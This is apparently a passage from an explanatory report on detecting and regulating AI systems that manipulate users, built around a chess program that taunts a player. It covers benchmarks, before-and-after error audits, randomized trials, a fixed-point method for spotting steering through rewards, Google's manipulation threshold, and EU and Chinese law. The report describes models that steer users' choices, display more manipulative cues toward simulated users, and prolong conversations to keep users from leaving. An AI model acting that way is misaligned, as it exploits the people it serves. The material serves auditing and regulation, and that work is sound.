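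Newer benchmarks cover more kinds of manipulation. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) has 401 examples in seven categories of harm, with safe and unsafe replies for comparison. *CogManip* (2026) tests models over several turns of conversation, which matters because a taunt may refer to something that happened much earlier. It also describes benchmarks in which one model tries to persuade another model playing the user.

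A good score on any of these tests may be a poor guide to how a product behaves, because the operator's instructions can change a model's behaviour. In Jiang and colleagues' study, the nine freely available models pushed the operator's eventual choice in 14% of replies when they had no goal and in 54% when they had an open instruction. Kran and colleagues could not systematically test the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots.

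Longer tests cost less with simulated users, but these are a poor substitute for people in testing whether a taunt impairs performance. A language model playing Nora can write that its hands are shaking and then choose the best move, or it can blunder because that suits the character. Neither result shows what would happen to a person whose worries were taking up working memory. Simulated users can also change the behaviour of the model being tested. Google's model, for example, used more manipulative cues with simulated people than with real ones. Simulated users are more useful for finding out whether a program sends taunts at all (step 3 of the chain) than for measuring the effects of those taunts.

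### Comparing errors before and after a taunt

A company's records include real people's mistakes, which benchmarks lack. An auditor can compare a player's moves before and after each taunt, but the result depends heavily on which moves the auditor counts.

Suppose the program taunts Nora after every serious blunder. She loses an average of 140 hundredths of a pawn per move over the three moves ending with the blunder, and 70 per move over the three moves after the taunt, so the taunt seems to have helped her. If the auditor leaves out the blunder, the average before the taunt is 50, and the taunt seems to have done harm. But suppose players who blunder and aren't taunted lose an average of 68 per move over their next three moves, because their positions have become difficult. The taunt would then account for only 2 of the 20 extra hundredths Nora loses per move.

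The last comparison is the best of the three, but it could also mislead. The program may have stayed silent after some blunders because its affect model classified those players as calm, and calm players might have played better than Nora anyway. An auditor can adjust for the position, the clock and the players' ratings, but not for anything missing from the records.

Switching the messages off for randomly chosen players solves this problem. The players who receive taunts and those who don't will then be alike on average in skill, temper, tiredness and everything else, including things nobody recorded. Any difference in errors beyond what chance would produce must come from the messages. The company should randomize by player instead of by message, because a taunt on move 19 might still bother someone on move 30. It should also count players who quit.

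Companies already run tests like this. Meta compared randomly chosen groups of users in week-long trials of its chatbots to measure engagement. A game company could count errors in the same way, with far more people than a laboratory would have. With 100,000 players in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as about 0.013 standard deviations.

An outside auditor can't switch off a feature on the company's computers, but might approximate this with a browser extension that hides the chat box in a randomly chosen half of each volunteer's games. The program would still send its taunts, so any difference in play would come from people seeing them. But the volunteers would know when the chat box was missing and might expect to play better without it. Hiding it also wouldn't separate the effect of the insults from that of the interruptions. That would require neutral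 messages, as in the laboratory.

### Detecting steering through rewards

A program can also influence people without writing anything, as Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary did by controlling when each square gave a reward. *Attractor Inversion*, a paper by George, Iyer and colleagues for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a way to detect such influence from people's choices.

Researchers fit a neural network with only four internal units to the choices people make in a simple game. Because the network is so small, the researchers can plot how a person's preference changes after each kind of event. If the same event kept happening, the preference would drift towards a certain level, called a fixed point, and stay there.

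The researchers tested the method on two tasks of the kinds that Dezfouli and colleagues used, a choice between two options and a test of response inhibition. In the first task, they looked at the fixed point for choosing a particular option and getting nothing. It was −0.24 in normal play and +1.11 when an adversary controlled the rewards (p < .001). If these numbers are ordinary log-odds, the probability of making a given choice would settle at 44% in normal play and 75% under the adversary:

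probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−L))

In the second task, the fixed point (L) for signals to hold back also changed sign, from −2.81 to +1.32 (p = .013).

The proposed audit fits the network to each user's records, calculates the fixed point for unrewarded choices, and flags users who have drifted outside the normal range. The auditor would not need the company's code, and the company could not avoid detection by choosing its words carefully.

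However, the auditor would need records of people playing without manipulation to know what is normal. An innocent change to the game, such as a new level with fewer rewards, might also move the fixed point. An unusual result would therefore be a reason to investigate how the company sets its rewards, not proof that it wanted to steer anyone. The auditor could also miss manipulation by checking the wrong fixed point. In the first task, George and colleagues found no significant change in how people responded to being rewarded (p = .396), so an audit of that response alone would have missed the adversary.

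The researchers also report that a person's fixed point at the start predicts how susceptible they are, with a correlation of −0.60 and a slope of −0.86. This may be weaker evidence than it seems if susceptibility means the change from the starting value, because someone whose first measurement is too high by chance will usually seem to fall later. Even two unrelated random measurements with the same spread would give a correlation of −0.71 and a slope of −1 between the first measurement and the change. A better test would measure the starting point twice, once for the prediction and once to calculate the change.

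The method is also limited here because it detects changes in choices, not emotions. It suits games with a few repeated options better than chess, where the same position rarely comes up twice.

### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

Companies can also set limits for their own models. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for severe risks from advanced AI, uses "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could become seriously dangerous without further safeguards. King (2026) reports in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google has added an exploratory level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that people could misuse to systematically change others' beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm.

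Google based its tests for this on research by Akbulut and colleagues, and has published the materials so that others can repeat the studies with human participants. King writes that the company plans to study sound, video, images and AI agents next, and is exploring how to test higher-stakes situations ethically.

A chess program that taunts people would probably fall far below this threshold, because a lost game is not severe harm. The tests also measure persuasion rather than impairment. Impairment might reach the threshold in a job where mistakes are dangerous, such as air traffic control, but a test would have to measure errors to detect that impairment.

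### The European and Chinese rules

The EU AI Act has two bans on influencing people and a third on reading their emotions. According to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, the first two apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to, and significant harm is at least reasonably likely. China's rules for humanlike AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, ban emotional manipulation.

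| Rule | Conduct | Intent or effect? | Change in behaviour | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 5(1)(a) | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Either | Less able to make an informed decision, and so makes a different one | Significant, and caused or reasonably likely |
| EU, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation | Either | Materially distorted | Significant, and caused or reasonably likely |
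| EU, Article 5(1)(f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Neither | None needed | None needed |
| China, Article 8 | Emotional manipulation by a humanlike service | No separate test of intent | An unreasonable decision | Harm to the user's legitimate rights and interests |

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the European bans. The Commission approved a draft in February 2025, and the final text dates from 29 July. Courts don't have to follow the guidelines. According to EPR, they cover physical, psychological, financial and economic harm.

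The July 2026 amendments added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*). The amending regulation's recitals, which set out its reasons, describe no change to the older bans on manipulation.

The ban on reading emotions is the easiest to break, because a violation doesn't require anyone to be harmed. It stops employers from using AI to track their staff's emotions, as Foo reports in *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*, although there are exceptions for medical and safety reasons. It would not stop a chess site from estimating its customers' moods. The Act also defines emotion recognition as using biometric data, such as a face or voice, so a program that guesses Nora's mood from the quality of her moves may not count. Emotion-recognition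 systems that aren't banned are "high-risk" under the Act, but the amendments postponed the main duties for their makers from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

China's rules apply to a narrower group of products. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services that imitate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction, but not customer service, work assistants or education. They probably wouldn't cover a chess program with a few scripted taunts, but they would cover an AI companion that also plays chess.

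One of the rules covers the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues studied. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not prolong the conversation to delay the exit. A regulator can check this from a transcript, without proving that anyone felt guilty or made a bad decision. Providers must also submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

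The fines are small, however. Latham & Watkins puts them at about $1,500 to $15,000 for refusing to correct a violation or for serious cases, and up to about $30,000 if the violation harms someone's life or health. An order to stop providing the service could cost a company much more. Under the EU AI Act, fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

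### Applying the EU test to a taunting opponent

If Nora's chess site operated in the EU and its program sent taunts that made players blunder, the taunts would first have to count as a purposefully manipulative technique. Freshfields, a law firm, describes these as techniques that are designed to influence or control behaviour, or that objectively aim to do so. Good evidence would include an instruction to upset players, or training records showing that the program kept its taunts because they led to wins. The case would be weaker if the program had copied its banter from chess forums and taunted everyone alike, because incidental manipulation may not count.

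The law also requires that a decision be appreciably impaired. Losing a queen in chess by moving too fast could count, though the lawmakers were probably thinking of decisions about money or health. Randomly switching off the taunts for some players would give the best evidence that the taunts caused the errors. But in a test with 100,000 players per group, an effect could be statistically significant and still far too small to be "appreciable".

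Nora's emotional state matters to the scientific question, but the regulator would not have to prove that she was angry or anxious, because the legal test is about the technique, the decision and the harm. A taunt that impaired her play only by distracting her could therefore also meet the second requirement.

Most such cases would fail the harm requirement. Losing a free game is hardly significant harm. But suppose players bet £2 a game against the site, play ten games a week, and win 45% of them instead of 50% because of the taunts. Each win that becomes a loss costs a player £4, so the taunts cost each player £2 a week, or about £104 a year. That is not much for most people, but across a million players it would be £104 million a year. Since the ban also covers harm to groups, a regulator could argue that the total is significant.

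The case against the site would be stronger if it had learned that children or people deep in debt kept betting after a taunt, and had targeted them. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities could then apply, and the regulator would not need to show that the taunts were a manipulative technique. A short temper is not a protected vulnerability, so if the site targeted adults who anger easily, the regulator would have to rely on the ban on manipulative techniques.

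Calling the taunts an experiment would not exempt the site from the Act. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the Act does not apply to research and testing before a system reaches the market, but this exception does not cover real-world testing. A site could measure the harm lawfully by switching the messages off for some of the players it already taunts, though it would have to stop taunting the rest if the results showed that it was breaking the law.
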